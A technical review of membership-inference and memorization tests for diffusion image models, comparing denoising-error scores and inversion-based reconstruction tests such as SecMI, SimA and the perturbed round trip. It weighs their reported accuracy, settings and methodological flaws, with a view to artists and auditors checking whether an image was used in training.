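At t = 100 on the standard linear noise schedule, ᾱₜ is about 0.90 and the factor in front of ‖x‖ is about 0.16. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a high-contrast member with a typical pixel value of 0.6 would score about 0.10 per pixel. A plain grey non-member that differs from a training image by only 0.02 per pixel would score about 0.06 and look more like a member. Giving the model √ᾱₜ · x as input, as DIME does, removes the ‖x‖ term.

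| Score | What it measures | Source of the noise | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Error in predicting known noise | Random draw | 1 per draw |
| SecMI | Change in the prediction over one inversion step | DDIM inversion | 12, or as few as 3 |
| PIA | Change in the prediction between level 0 and level t | The network's first prediction | 2 |
| SimA | Length of the predicted noise | None | 1 |

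For all four, the tester must be able to enter any image at any noise level and read the predicted noise, but does not need gradients. Matsumoto and colleagues call this access white-box, Rao and colleagues call it grey-box, and Duan and colleagues call it query-based. A service that returns only finished pictures does not provide it.

Someone who has only the generated images is much less able to identify members. Matsumoto and colleagues generated 12,000 images from each model trained on 12,000 images and tried to identify members from these outputs alone. The AUC was 0.503 on both datasets, about the same as guessing. Duan and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared 25,000 generated images with the members and with the non-members, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 9.66 to the members and 9.85 to the non-members, so the generated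 images were barely closer to the members.

### How the scores compare on pixel models

Rao and colleagues tested all four scores on the same models. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on 25,000 images and the CelebA model on 30,000, with an equal number held out for each. The ImageNet model was OpenAI's Guided Diffusion, which works directly on pixels.

| Score | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CelebA | AUC, ImageNet | TPR at 1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 1% FPR, CelebA | TPR at 1% FPR, ImageNet |
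|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.847 | 0.760 | 0.604 | 24.1% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| SecMI | 0.897 | 0.815 | 0.826 | 33.4% | 14.6% | 34.7% |
| PIA | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.664 | 29.5% | 18.4% | 9.9% |
| SimA | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.898 | 35.9% | 20.9% | 21.7% |

The three scores without random noise have a higher AUC than the loss on every dataset. They differ little from each other on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so SecMI's extra evaluations bring little improvement there. On ImageNet they differ widely, and their ranking depends on the measure. SimA has the highest AUC, but SecMI identifies many more members at 1% FPR. The ImageNet non-members again came from ImageNetV2, and the scores may differ between the two collections regardless of membership.

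The figures at 1% FPR also vary between studies of the same model. Duan and colleagues reported that SecMI found 9.1% of CIFAR-10 members, with an AUC of 0.881. Rao and colleagues used the model and data split that Duan's team had released and got 33.4%, with an AUC of 0.897. Part of the difference may come from the noise level, which Duan and colleagues fixed at 100. Rao and colleagues tried levels from 0 to 300 and reported the best result for each score, which makes their results somewhat optimistic because they chose the level on the same images they used for evaluation.

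(The formula for SecMI in Rao and colleagues' comparison contains a random noise draw, which is not in Duan and colleagues' definition. Anyone implementing the test should follow the original. The comparison itself reused the original code where possible.)

Duan and colleagues also tried replacing the threshold with a small neural network that takes the error at each pixel as input. This raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.951 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 9.1% to 38.0%. They trained the network on 20% of the members and 20% of the non-members, so this method suits a developer auditing its own model better than an outsider who does not know any members.

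### Choosing the noise level

The reported best noise level differs across studies, but comparing values of ᾱₜ instead of timestep numbers removes part of the difference. The ᾱₜ values in the last three rows below assume the standard linear schedule.

| Study | Score | Effective levels | ᾱₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and colleagues, cosine schedule | Loss | Peak at 350 | 0.7 |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, linear schedule | Loss | Peak at 200 | 0.7 |
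| Hu and Pang, 1,000 training images | Loss | Perfect at 200, nearly perfect at 500 | 0.66, 0.08 |
| Duan and colleagues | SecMI | 50 to 150 | 0.97 to 0.79 |
| Rao and colleagues | SimA | 10 to 300 | 0.998 to 0.40 |

The two peaks that Matsumoto and colleagues found are 150 timesteps apart, but they correspond to the same mixture of image and noise. Some models number the noise levels in the opposite direction, including one tested by Hu and Pang in which level 0 is the noisiest. For that model, the loss worked best around t = 800. At t = 200, the best setting for their other model, it found 0.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

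Over-training widens the range of noise levels at which the loss reveals membership. On Hu and Pang's model with 1,000 training images, the loss identified 99.5% of members at 1% FPR even at t = 500, where almost all of the mixture is noise. On their model with 30,000 images, only levels below about t = 400 gave a usable signal, which peaked near t = 250. Because nearly every level works on a heavily over-trained model, a study of one gives little guidance on the best level for an ordinary model.

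The type of score probably matters too. The loss works best at heavier noise than SecMI does. At very light noise, the network has to separate a faint random pattern from the image's texture, and its error may depend more on that texture than on whether it trained on the image. SecMI and SimA do not require the network to recover a random pattern. No one has tested this explanation directly, though, and the studies also differ in their models and data.

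Studies agree more about the extremes of the noise range, where the test works poorly. At the heaviest noise, every input looks like pure noise and the network's prediction hardly depends on the image. At the very lightest noise, trained networks do not match the ideal denoiser. Hu and Pang found that the loss identified 36.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate at the first noise level, compared with 100% at t = 200, and attributed the drop to unstable training at that level. Rao and colleagues point out that when there is almost no noise, the network is trained only on inputs very close to its training images. Its predictions for inputs between those images can be small enough in magnitude to make an unseen image look like a member.

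Averaging the error over all noise levels, instead of choosing one, can weaken the test. When Matsumoto and colleagues did this with the cosine schedule, the AUC fell from 0.552 to 0.535 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.636 to 0.597 on CelebA, because most levels carry little signal.

The best approach is to choose the noise level on some images of known membership and measure accuracy on others. Without such images, a reasonable starting point for a pixel model is a level where ᾱₜ is between 0.7 and 0.9, which is roughly t = 100 to 200 on the linear schedule. The tester should choose the level before scoring the disputed image, because trying many levels and reporting the lowest score would raise the false positive rate.

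### Prompts, norms and training details

The method for turning a map of errors into a single number also affects the result. Rao and colleagues found that SimA worked best with the ℓ₄ norm, which gives more weight to the largest errors by raising each entry to the fourth power before adding them up. PIA also uses this norm, while SecMI and the loss use ordinary Euclidean distance. The advantage of ℓ₄ is slight, and Rao and colleagues call it "somewhat mysterious".

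For a text-to-image model, the tester must also choose a prompt. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on half of the COCO validation set, which contains varied, captioned photographs, and applied SecMI with three kinds of prompt. The AUC was 0.875 with the original captions, 0.820 with captions that another model generated from the images, and 0.720 with the null prompt. A tester without the original caption can therefore recover much of the loss by generating one. On a set of similar-looking Pokémon pictures, the null prompt lowered the AUC only from 0.891 to 0.860, and the TPR at 1% FPR rose.

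Rao and colleagues repeated the COCO experiment and found that the original captions raised SecMI's AUC by only one point, from 0.691 to 0.701. They fine-tuned the model for 50,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for Duan and colleagues, and longer training may teach the model to associate each image with its own caption. On the ImageNet pixel model, supplying the correct class label raised SimA's AUC by 2 points but lowered SecMI's by 9.

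Training choices also affect how easily training images can be identified. Many developers randomly mirror images during training, so the network in effect has two versions of each to learn. Duan and colleagues found that SecMI classified 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the model had been trained this way, and more than 90% when it had not. Developers also often publish weights averaged during training, and these revealed somewhat more about which images were in the training set than the unaveraged weights did.

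### Why latent models seem to leak less

The results so far come mostly from models that work on pixels. Stable Diffusion and many other large image models work on latents, and the same scores can do much worse on them. Rao and colleagues compared Guided Diffusion with a public latent diffusion model, both trained on ImageNet, using the same 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members.

| Score | AUC, pixel model | AUC, latent model | TPR at 1% FPR, pixel model | TPR at 1% FPR, latent model |
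|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.604 | 0.479 | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| SecMI | 0.826 | 0.569 | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| PIA | 0.664 | 0.568 | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| SimA | 0.898 | 0.561 | 21.7% | 2.0% |

Rao and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder is responsible, because it discards some of the fine detail that would distinguish a training image from a similar unseen one. However, the two models were developed separately and differ in more than the autoencoder, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

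They therefore ran a more controlled experiment on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder was a β-VAE, which minimizes

reconstruction error + β · KL

The KL term measures how far the distribution of latents for each image is from a standard Gaussian. A larger β pulls the latents towards the same distribution and leaves less room for detail about individual images. Rao and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten values of β between 0 and 1. They then trained a diffusion model on the latents from each for 2,048 passes, to make sure there would be something to detect.

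A very small β made the tests slightly more accurate than β = 0. Beyond that, accuracy fell steadily as β rose, as expected if compression removes the signal. The quality of the generated images hardly changed until β was much larger. Training the autoencoder against a second network, itself trained to distinguish reconstructions from originals, also made members harder to identify and improved image quality. The quality measure used only 1,000 generated images per model, so small differences in it mean little.

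The autoencoder evidently affects how much a latent model leaks, but does not prevent leakage. In a second paper, *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) trained a latent model on CIFAR-10 for 2,048 passes. SimA had an AUC of 0.891 on this model, almost the same as its 0.905 on the CIFAR-10 pixel model. The autoencoder had trained on the same members, so some of the signal may come from it fitting their latents more closely than those of unseen images.

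Detection results on fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion depend heavily on the length of training. In their first paper, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.4 on 2,500 COCO images for 50,000 steps, and SimA had an AUC of 0.665 and a TPR of 3.0% at 1% FPR. In their second, they used 100,000 steps with the same learning rate and number of images, and the AUC was 0.937 and the TPR 29.8%. A high accuracy reported for "Stable Diffusion" may therefore come from a model over-trained on a few thousand images.

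The original Stable Diffusion is much harder to test. Duan and colleagues used 2,500 images from its training data as members and 2,500 COCO images as non-members, and SecMI had an AUC of about 0.70 and a TPR of about 18.5% at 1% FPR. Rao and colleagues used the same two sources to test version 1.5 and got an AUC of 0.56 and a TPR of 1.2% at the same FPR. Because the members and non-members come from different sources, neither result measures the effect of membership alone. Some of Duan and colleagues' members may also never have been used in training, since they note that version 1.4 trained for less than one full pass over the dataset they sampled.

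Rao and colleagues also drew non-members from another part of LAION, the collection that supplied the training data, and filtered them for similar quality. SimA's AUC was 0.633, but the loss had an AUC of 0.370, meaning members usually had higher losses than non-members. Training on an image should not raise its loss, so the two groups probably still differed in the kinds of images they contained. That difference could also have inflated SimA's AUC.

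### Which latents and coordinates carry the signal

The second paper by Rao and colleagues looks at where the signal sits in a latent model. The decoder does not treat every latent z equally. In some places, a small change in z alters the image a great deal, and in others it hardly matters. With J as the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to z, the local distortion is

√det(JᵀJ)

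This is the factor by which the decoder enlarges a tiny region around z. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for large latents, so Rao and colleagues add up the logarithms of the 20 largest singular values of J, which measure the amount of stretching in the directions where it is greatest.

They divided the images into four groups by distortion and ran SimA within each group. Members were generally easier to identify in the groups with higher distortion. The differences were large on CIFAR-10 and small on CelebA, where all the faces have similar distortion. On ImageNet, the order of the groups reversed at around t = 70, and the expected pattern held only at heavier noise. Distortion correlated with fine visual detail on CIFAR-10 (0.72) and ImageNet (0.64), so failing to detect a plain image in a latent model is weaker evidence that it was absent from the training set than failing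 to detect a detailed one.

The same idea applies to each number zᵢ within a latent. The influence of zᵢ is the squared length of the change in the image per unit change in zᵢ, which is the i-th diagonal entry of JᵀJ. To estimate it without computing J in full, the tester draws a random array v the size of the image, uses automatic differentiation to compute Jᵀv, squares each entry, and averages the results over several draws. Rao and colleagues found that eight draws were enough. The estimate requires gradients through the decoder but not through the diffusion network.

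The tester then computes any of the four scores as usual, but leaves out the 40% of coordinates with the least influence before taking the norm. The table gives the results for SimA, with a control that leaves out 40% of coordinates at random. The first three models were trained from scratch on latents, and the last three are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Training data | AUC, all | AUC, random 60% | AUC, top 60% | TPR at 1% FPR, all | TPR at 1% FPR, top 60% |
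|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 19.9% | 24.6% |
| CelebA | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| COCO | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.969 | 29.8% | 49.4% |
| Flickr30k | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

The filter also improved the loss, SecMI and PIA attacks on every dataset. This consistency is more convincing than any single figure. The largest improvement, on Pokémon, comes from a test with 417 non-members. A 1% limit allows only four false positives in that test, so a few images can change the result considerably.

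Rao and colleagues varied the proportion they removed on a subset of ImageNet. The AUC peaked at 0.726 when they removed 40%, but the TPR at 1% FPR peaked at 9.0% when they removed 70%. The most influential tenth of the coordinates gave an AUC of 0.660 on its own, not far below the 0.697 for all of them, while the least influential tenth gave 0.547. By contrast, smoothing away fine detail in the decoded images, which helps on pixel models, made the loss and PIA less accurate on Stable Diffusion.

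The decoder plays no part in training the diffusion network, so it is unclear why it should matter. The diffusion loss compares noise maps in latent space, and no signal passes through the decoder, yet Rao and colleagues suggest that influential coordinates receive a stronger training signal through it. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the effect to how the autoencoder arranges the latents. One possibility is that coordinates with little effect on the decoder's output contain little information about the image. The network would then have little to memorize in them, and its errors there would only add noise to the score.

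## Scoring an image by inverting and regenerating it

Inverting an image and then regenerating it runs the whole sampler in both directions, so it takes far more computation than a denoising-error score, which uses only one or a few of the network's predictions. But it produces a picture that someone without technical training can compare with the original. One version of the test also works without access to the suspect model's noise predictions.

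### The procedure and its settings

For a latent model such as Stable Diffusion, the test has four steps:

1. Encode the image as a latent, z₀ = E(x). The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each latent value. Use the mean, because a random draw would make the score change from run to run.
2. Run DDIM inversion from z₀ up to a chosen noise level.
3. Run the DDIM sampler from there back to level 0, and call the result z̃₀.
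4. Measure the distance between z̃₀ and z₀, or decode z̃₀ and compare the images.

A pixel model needs no encoding or decoding.

The tester has to choose a prompt for inversion and a prompt for regeneration. The null prompt requires only the image. The original caption can strengthen the signal, but the result then applies to the image and caption as a pair. A third option is to regenerate with an unrelated prompt and measure how much the image changes.

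With any prompt except the null prompt, the guidance scale also affects reconstruction accuracy. Reconstruction is most accurate when inversion and regeneration use the same low scale. A higher scale during regeneration moves the image off the path it followed during inversion.

Depth is the noise level at which the inversion stops. Inverting all the way to the maximum level, T, accumulates the error of every step, and the sampler then has to rebuild the whole image. Stopping earlier preserves much of the image. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the image's weight in the mixture of image and noise is about 0.65 at level 400 and 0.07 at level 1,000.

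The last choice is the distance measure. The L1 distance adds up absolute differences, so it responds to small changes spread over the whole image, such as altered texture. The L2 distance squares the differences first, which gives large errors more weight. Jiang and colleagues found L1 better for most of the methods they compared. On images generated by Stable Diffusion, switching from L1 to L2 lowered the AUC of plain null-prompt inversion from 0.739 to 0.690. SimA, by contrast, worked best with a norm that emphasizes the largest errors, so the best norm for a denoising error need not be the best one here. Perceptual embeddings largely ignore small changes in texture. They suit tests in which the regenerated image may show something else, such as a different face.

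### Measuring the autoencoder's error separately

A pixel-by-pixel comparison also counts the detail that the autoencoder loses. Write x_A = D(E(x)) for the image after it has passed through the encoder and decoder alone. The squared pixel error of the round trip is then

‖x − D(z̃₀)‖² = ‖x − x_A‖² + ‖x_A − D(z̃₀)‖² + 2⟨x − x_A, x_A − D(z̃₀)⟩

The first term on the right is the autoencoder's error and the second is the diffusion model's. The third depends on whether the two errors point in the same direction, and it can be negative. Subtracting the autoencoder's error from the total therefore does not isolate the diffusion model's error. It is better to measure the second term directly, by comparing the regenerated picture with x_A, or to compare the latents z̃₀ and z₀, as Jiang and colleagues do.

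The invented figures below show why this matters. They assume that the third term is zero.

| Image | Truth | Autoencoder error | Diffusion error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street | member | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| Clear sky | non-member | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |

The diffusion model reconstructs the member, an image of a crowd, twice as well as the non-member, an image of a plain sky. But the member has the higher total error, because the autoencoder reconstructs the sky much better than the crowd.

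The autoencoder's error is still worth recording. If it is large, much of the image's detail never reached the diffusion model, so a low latent distance cannot show whether the model stored that detail. Comparing latents also doesn't remove all of the autoencoder's influence, since the autoencoder may have trained on the same members.

### Why an accurate round trip separates so little

The ideal denoiser always moves an image towards the nearest training images. If inversion starts from a training image xᵢ at a very low noise level, the denoiser's estimate of the clean image is xᵢ itself, so it predicts almost no noise. Each inversion step then does little more than scale down the image's values, and regeneration restores them.

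Now take an unseen image x whose nearest training image is xᵢ. The denoiser treats the difference between them as noise:

ε̂ = (x − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ) / σ

The next inversion step moves to √ᾱₜ₊₁ · xᵢ + σₜ₊₁ · ε̂. As long as xᵢ is still the nearest training image there, the denoiser predicts the same ε̂. The approximation behind DDIM inversion is then exact, so the sampler returns the unseen image unchanged, even though all its clean-image estimates were wrong. Error arises only if the path crosses into a region where another training image is nearer.

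Denoising error and reconstruction error can thus differ sharply for the same image. Trained networks aren't ideal denoisers, but Song and colleagues reconstructed unseen CIFAR-10 images almost exactly, which is consistent with the argument. Jiang and colleagues judged by eye that plain inversion reproduced memorized and unmemorized images about equally well.

*Model Will Tell* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested an inversion variant of GAN-Leaks as a baseline. GAN-Leaks is an older membership test designed for another type of image generator. The variant's AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67 on four diffusion models. The more successful tests all make the reconstruction harder, by changing the model or the guidance between inversion and regeneration, hiding part of the image, or regenerating with a different prompt.

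### Inverting through the public base model

Many people download Stable Diffusion and fine-tune it on a small collection of their own. Suppose an artist suspects that one of these fine-tuned models used her pictures. She can set its starting noise and see the finished image, but cannot read its noise predictions, so she cannot run the inversion on that model. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, get round this by inverting on the public base model:

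1. Run DDIM inversion on the base model with the image's caption, using 100 steps.
2. Give the resulting noise and the same caption to the fine-tuned model, and generate an image in 50 steps.
3. Measure the L2 distance between this image and the original. A small distance indicates a member.

The method assumes that fine-tuning mostly preserves how the base model uses the noise. To check this, Lian and colleagues started the fine-tuned model from its own inverted noise and from the base model's, and compared which regions of the picture it attended to. The cosine similarity was about 0.97 after 50 passes over the fine-tuning data and about 0.90 after 300.

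Lian and colleagues attribute the signal to a flaw in the noise schedule, which leaves a trace of the image even at the last noise level. The image's weight there, √ᾱ_T, is 0.068 on Stable Diffusion's schedule, 0.0064 on the standard linear schedule and 0.00005 on the cosine schedule. A weight of 0.068 is too small to detect in any single latent value, but averaging over many values cancels most of the noise. The average of the noise over 1,000 values is typically about 0.03, so a broad area of light or dark can still be detectable. Lian and colleagues argue that the model learns to use this trace during training, and so connects the starting noise with its training images.

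Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because every model they tested used Stable Diffusion's noise schedule. It is unclear whether the signal would disappear with a schedule that erased the image completely. DDIM inversion also keeps much more information about the image in the noise than ordinary noising does, because it is designed to make the image recoverable.

To show the effect, Lian and colleagues first inverted images on the fine-tuned model itself and compared the results with images generated from random noise. The table gives the average distance from the original image.

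| Fine-tuning data | Members, random noise | Non-members, random noise | Members, inverted noise | Non-members, inverted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.278 | 0.506 |
| COCO | 0.403 | 0.496 | 0.247 | 0.539 |
| Flickr | 0.354 | 0.397 | 0.272 | 0.446 |

On COCO, images regenerated from random noise are closer to their originals for members than for non-members, because the fine-tuned model has learned something from the members' captions. Starting from inverted noise more than doubles this gap, with a distance of 0.247 for members and 0.539 for non-members.

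Part of this increase comes from non-members ending up further from their originals than with random noise. An accurate round trip would bring every image closer. Lian and colleagues do not explain the result, but guidance is a likely cause. In their main experiments they invert with a guidance setting of 1 and generate with 3.5, so the sampler does not retrace its path, and the guidance magnifies any inversion error. If so, the members' advantage is that the fine-tuned model pulls them back towards the original when the path goes wrong. (Lian and colleagues' inversion formula adds 1 to the guidance setting, so their 1 corresponds to w = 2 in the notation used here.)

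The next table shows the accuracy of the full test when the inversion uses the base model. It includes SecMI for comparison, although SecMI needs the fine-tuned model's noise predictions. The second-to-last column gives the AUC with random noise and the original caption. The last column gives the AUC with inverted noise and a caption that another model wrote from the image.

| Fine-tuning data | Members | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | SecMI, AUC | SecMI, TPR at 1% FPR | AUC, random noise | AUC, written caption |
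|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 0.824 | 14.0% | 0.833 | 12.9% | 0.557 | – |
| Text-to-image-2M | 500 | 0.892 | 21.6% | 0.883 | 26.7% | 0.728 | 0.715 |
| COCO | 2,500 | 0.905 | 21.8% | 0.894 | 16.8% | 0.622 | 0.635 |
| Flickr | 1,000 | 0.762 | 16.0% | 0.764 | 14.4% | 0.573 | 0.578 |

The round trip performs about as well as SecMI but requires less access to the model. Its settings matter little on COCO, where the AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.91 for 25 to 200 inversion steps and guidance settings from 0 to 7.5. The method can also work when the exact base model is unknown. The fine-tuned models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and inverting with version 1.5 or 2.1 instead gave AUCs of 0.890 and 0.880, respectively. The AUC was 0.769 with SDXL-Turbo, which has a very different architecture.

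Inversion helps much less without the exact training caption. With written captions, the AUC drops to within about a point of what random noise achieves with the original caption. On COCO, the TPR at 1% FPR falls from 21.8% to 5.6%. SecMI's performance fell much less when Duan and colleagues gave it written captions. Lian and colleagues suggest that a wrong caption does more harm here because generation applies it at each of its many steps. The test is therefore unlikely to help much when an artist has only the picture.

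A defence that monitors memorization during fine-tuning and adjusts the training accordingly worked much better against SecMI than against the round trip. On COCO, it reduced SecMI's AUC from 0.894 to 0.512, but the round trip's only from 0.905 to 0.867. The round trip can therefore still identify training images when a denoising-error test fails. All these results come from models fine-tuned on at most a few thousand images, so they don't show how the test would perform on the original Stable Diffusion.

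A related test needs no inversion. Pang and Wang, in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, generate several images from the caption, compare each with the original using embeddings, and feed the similarities to a classifier. They report AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.93 on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on three datasets. The test works on a service that returns only finished images, but the tester must train the classifier on substitute models, using data that resembles the suspect model's training set. In some of their scenarios, half of this data came from the training set itself, and an outsider would seldom have those images.

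### Hiding part of the image

Fu and colleagues make reconstruction harder by degrading the most informative part of the image. Their method, Degrade-Restore-Compare, uses an attention network to find the most important 20% of pixels in a face photograph and replaces them with a heavily degraded version. The diffusion model then denoises the image. At each step, the tester resets the other 80% to a noised copy of the original, so that the model restores the degraded pixels to match their surroundings. A face recognition network then compares the restored face with the original. If the two faces match, the image was probably in the training set.

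On a CelebA model, the AUC was 0.989 and the TPR at 1% FPR was 80.5%, compared with 0.848 and 4.4% for SecMI. The results on CIFAR-10 were lower, at 0.931 and 12.2%. On a public model of Flickr faces they were 0.811 and 30.9%, but the non-members came from CelebA, so the score may partly distinguish the two collections rather than members from non-members.

A tester who hides the wrong amount or the wrong region of an image could easily miss a member. On CelebA, hiding 10% of the pixels gave an AUC of 0.548, which is close to chance, while hiding 20% gave 0.989 and hiding 50% gave 0.869. Fu and colleagues explain that the model can restore any face when little is missing and no face when too much is missing. When they hid the least important pixels instead, mostly background and hair, no version of the test had an AUC above 0.702.

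The method requires more access than the round trip on a fine-tuned model, because the tester has to alter the image at every denoising step. The score can also vary between runs because, although the sampler is deterministic, the noised copy of the surroundings uses fresh random noise at each step. It therefore makes sense to average the score over several runs.

### Regenerating with a different prompt

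Jiang and colleagues designed their test, Inversion-based Inference Perturbation, to find memorized images, not members in general. It builds on a score for prompts that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, had introduced. The score is the average difference that the prompt makes to the predicted noise:

d = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, C) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)‖

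This is the text-conditional noise magnitude. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise largely determines the layout and colours of the picture, and the text has a moderate influence. With a memorized prompt, the model produces the same picture from any starting noise, so the text has to overrule the noise, and the difference is large. On 500 memorized and 2,000 other prompts, the score from the first denoising step of a single image had an AUC of 0.960 and found 76% of the memorized prompts at a 1% false positive rate. (One sentence in the paper tells the reader to flag prompts whose score falls below the threshold. Given that memorized prompts score higher, this must be a slip.)

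To find a test that works without the original prompt, Jiang and colleagues started generating images from memorized and ordinary prompts, then switched to a meaningless prompt such as "ata" for the later steps. The memorized images changed visibly, particularly in texture, while the ordinary ones changed very little. The text-conditional noise also remained larger for the memorized images after the switch. The amount of change in the image and the size of the noise each separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.9.

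To apply this to an existing photograph, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the image and invert it with the null prompt for 20 of the usual 50 steps, to about noise level 400. This replaces the first part of the generation.
2. Start from the embedding of a random prompt. Adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the text-conditional noise magnitude over steps 10 to 20, measured on noised versions of the latent, while also keeping it close to the null embedding.
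3. Run the sampler back to level 0 with the adjusted embedding.
4. Compute two scores: the L1 distance between the original and regenerated latents, and the average text-conditional noise magnitude along the way. High values of either indicate a memorized image.

The second step lowers the magnitude for every image, and the test measures how much is left. This step is the hardest to reproduce because Jiang and colleagues do not state how many adjustments they make. The number matters because both quantities being minimized are zero when the embedding equals the null embedding, so an optimization that ran to the end would turn the test back into a plain round trip. It is also unclear whether they use guidance, since their sampling formula contains only the prompted prediction, while the settings for the baselines specify a scale of 7.5.

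The two scores are closely connected. With guidance scale w, replacing the null prompt by a prompt C changes the predicted noise by

w · (ε̂(zₜ, t, C) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅))

Under the null prompt, the sampler would almost retrace the path of the inversion. The new prompt pushes it off that path at every step, in proportion to the magnitude of the text-conditional noise. Images for which this magnitude is large should therefore end up further from where they started, which matches the test results.

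It is less clear why a memorized image reacts so strongly to an unrelated prompt. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the latent at this stage already contains the picture's main content and can trigger the response itself. *Finding DoRI* reports that the text embeddings that trigger a memorized image are spread throughout the embedding space, so an unrelated prompt may have some effect by chance. But an embedding that triggered the memorized image should bring the picture back to the original, and here the picture moves away from it.

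### How well the perturbed round trip detects memorized images

The main test used the same images as the plain-inversion results in the first section, which were memorized and unmemorized training images of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and non-members. A second test used images that the model generated from 500 memorized and 500 ordinary prompts. The table compares memorized with unmemorized training images, and images generated from memorized prompts with those generated from ordinary ones.

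| Score | AUC, training images | TPR at 1% FPR, training images | AUC, generated images | TPR at 1% FPR, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inversion, null prompt | 0.938 | 38.8% | 0.738 | 6.6% |
| Adding random noise and denoising | 0.721 | 0.0% | 0.933 | 71.5% |
| Restoring hidden pixels | 0.671 | 0.7% | 0.920 | 62.8% |
| SecMI | 0.584 | 0.0% | 0.630 | 5.6% |
| PIA | 0.507 | 0.0% | 0.710 | 8.9% |
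| Perturbed round trip, distance | 0.999 | 98.7% | 0.964 | 86.6% |
| Perturbed round trip, noise magnitude | 0.995 | 84.2% | 0.978 | 92.0% |

On training images, the distance score finds 150 of the 152 memorized images, compared with 59 for plain inversion. The membership scores SecMI and PIA are close to chance, and they do no better against non-members, with AUCs of 0.557 and 0.536. They therefore miss even images that this model can reproduce almost exactly.

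The results on generated images are less relevant to an owner checking a photograph. Plain inversion does much worse on these images, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to generated images being easy to recover whether or not the prompt was memorized. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists an AUC of 0.665 and a TPR of 18.2% for plain inversion on generated images.

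Most of the improvement on training images comes from the shallow inversion. Jiang and colleagues tested each component separately:

| Inversion | Regeneration | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Null prompt | 0.938 | 38.8% |
| Full | Adjusted prompt | 0.970 | 66.4% |
| Shallow | Null prompt | 0.993 | 79.6% |
| Shallow | Adjusted prompt | 0.999 | 98.7% |

The paper does not name the prompt in the third row, but it must be the null prompt, because the noise magnitude is not available there. Stopping the inversion early doubles the number of memorized images found and needs no optimization. This version could be a starting point for a simple memorization test, although it was no better than plain inversion on generated images.

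The near-perfect figures also depend on a wide gap between the two groups. Jiang and colleagues selected images using SSCD, a network trained to recognize copies. They classed training images with a similarity score above 0.7 as memorized and those below 0.15 as unmemorized, and left out those in between. Lowering the cutoff for memorized images to 0.4 added partial copies and raised their number to 1,626. The distance score then detected 68.9% of them at a 1% false positive rate. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the same cutoff, it detected 48.9%. An image in a real dispute may well be a partial copy.

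Small edits to an image affect the perturbed test much less than they affect plain inversion. On version 1.5, Jiang and colleagues flipped, rotated and recoloured the images before testing them. The share of memorized images detected fell from 87.4% to 85.3% with the distance score, and from 47.4% to 3.2% with plain inversion. They ran the same experiment on version 1.4, but the paper's training-image results for it are identical to those for a different experiment, which used unedited images and the L2 distance, so at least one set must be wrong.

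None of these comparisons rules out that the memorized images are a different kind of picture. Jiang and colleagues did not run the direct check, which is to score the same images with a model that has not memorized them. If the images still stood out, the score would depend on their appearance.

### Whether a low or a high error indicates a positive

In most of these tests, the positives reconstruct better than the negatives. In the perturbed round trip, they reconstruct worse.

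| Test | Positives | What guides the regeneration | Positives reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion through the base model | Members of a fine-tuning set | The image's own caption | Better |
| Degrade-Restore-Compare | Members | The visible part of the image | Better |
| Perturbed round trip | Memorized images | An unrelated prompt | Worse |
| Plain round trip | Memorized images | The null prompt | Not stated |

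The first three results are compatible. When the sampler receives the image's own caption or most of its pixels, whatever the model has learned about the image helps the sampler return to the original. The model's strong response to text makes the image easy to reproduce with the right prompt, but it leads the sampler away from the original when the prompt is unrelated. The positive examples also differ. The fine-tuned models had trained on all their members many times, while the 152 memorized images are a tiny and unusual fraction of Stable Diffusion's training set.

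The plain round trip's AUC of 0.938 shows that the memorized images had different reconstruction errors from the others, but Jiang and colleagues never state whether the errors were lower or higher. They report one similarity score for all four versions in their comparison of components, which suggests that they scored all four in the same direction. If so, memorized images also reconstructed worse under the null prompt.

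However, about thirty of the baseline AUCs in the paper are between 0.50 and 0.55, and no baseline AUC is below 0.5. If a score carries no information and its direction is fixed in advance, its AUC should be slightly below 0.5 about half the time. These AUCs are not independent, since many of them share images, but the pattern suggests that Jiang and colleagues may have chosen the direction separately for each baseline, after seeing which one worked.

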